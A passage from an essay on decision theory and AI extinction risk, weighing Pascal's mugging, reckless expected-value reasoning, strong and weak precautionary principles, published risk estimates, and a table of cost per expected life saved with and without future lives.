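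But recklessness also has strange results. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any of its possible prizes, and every winner should want to swap their prize for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories face a version of this problem, given some very plausible assumptions. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

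Being unsure which theory of value is right may not prevent recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who weighs the theories by their expected utility will be reckless if she gives any credence at all to recklessness.

All of these replies have serious drawbacks. But the most troublesome cases involve either numbers far larger than those in ordinary policy or probabilities that nobody could measure. A person can reasonably refuse the mugger without knowing which principle justifies the refusal, and still use expected value for a 1% chance of a known loss.

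### Precautions on both sides

Some people prefer a rule that doesn't need probabilities. Under a strong precautionary principle, nobody may do something that could cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it won't. A developer would have to prove that a new model was safe before training it, whether critics put the risk at 10% or one in a billion. The rule is appealing when the harm would be permanent and experts can't agree on a number.

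However, people who want opposite precautions can each appeal to the precautionary principle. Building advanced AI might lead to human extinction, but refusing to build it might leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic. Nobody can prove that either course is safe, so the principle forbids both. Pascal can't use it to justify refusing the mugger either, because he can't prove that refusing is harmless.

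The same conflict arises over restrictions on AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, while supporters of restrictions believe the opposite. One reader objects in a comment that if forecasts of this risk are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about the effect of restrictions either. To choose between the two dangers, a government has to judge which is more likely, a judgment the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

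Under a weaker principle, uncertainty about a harm does not justify delaying a cheap precaution. This avoids the contradiction, but deciding whether a precaution is cheap still requires comparing its cost with the probability and size of the harm.

### Is AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that some people consider extinction almost immeasurably bad because it would prevent every future life. On that view, reducing the risk would always be everyone's top priority, however small the probability.

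They also worry about arguments with smaller stakes. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. They say this figure, taken at face value, could justify vastly more spending on AI risk, or even a halt to AI development. They think it would be very unwise to base such decisions on numbers that weren't produced by a sound method.

A 1% chance isn't tiny. Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with high stakes, even if the probability is substantial. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low.

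Many estimates in the debate are well above 1%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

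Ordinary safety policy acts on much lower risks. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, ten times the usual British limit on a worker's annual risk of death. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 3% by 2100, or about 1 in 2,600 a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is above the British limit for a member of the public. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,500 a year, is nearly fifty times the level Britain treats as broadly acceptable.

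The dispute is therefore about whether to believe these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence before taking them seriously. That demand is reasonable, but rejecting 3% as unsupported doesn't show that the true figure is one in a billion. That claim would also need strong arguments.

### Present lives and future ones

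Even if the risk is substantial, a particular precaution may have only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe. The decision should depend on how far the precaution lowers the risk. The table shows the cost per expected life saved by a hypothetical $1 billion programme, counting either only the eight billion people alive now or an illustrative 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Cost per life, present people only | Cost per life, with 10¹⁶ future lives |
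|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $125 | $0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | $125,000 | $0.10 |
| 1 in a billion | $125 million | $100 |
| 1 in a trillion | $125 billion | $100,000 |

Present lives alone justify the programme if it lowers the risk by one in a million, since rich countries commonly spend more than $125,000 to save a life. If it lowers the risk by one in a billion, the case depends entirely on future lives. The same is true of the claims that preventing extinction should come before everything else, however small the probability, and that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people.

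The hardest number to justify is how much a policy would reduce the risk. Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, points out that judging a policy requires an estimate of its effect, which a forecast of the total risk doesn't provide. If a policy might raise the risk as easily as lower it, counting more future lives makes both possibilities more important without showing which is more likely.

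When many people each contribute a little to reducing a risk, it makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole than each contribution separately. If a million people each give $1,000 to a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, each donation has about a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. Donors who ignored any chance below one in a million would all keep their money, and a worthwhile programme would go unfunded.

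This defence doesn't work for every small contribution. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, arguing from plausible beliefs about how everyday actions might affect humanity's distant future. A one in 10²⁰ chance that buying the pint would save humanity would be worth far less than the beer if only people alive today counted. It is therefore useful to check any argument about AI risk by repeating it with present lives alone. If the conclusion no longer follows, its defender needs to justify both the number of future lives and the tiny change in probability.
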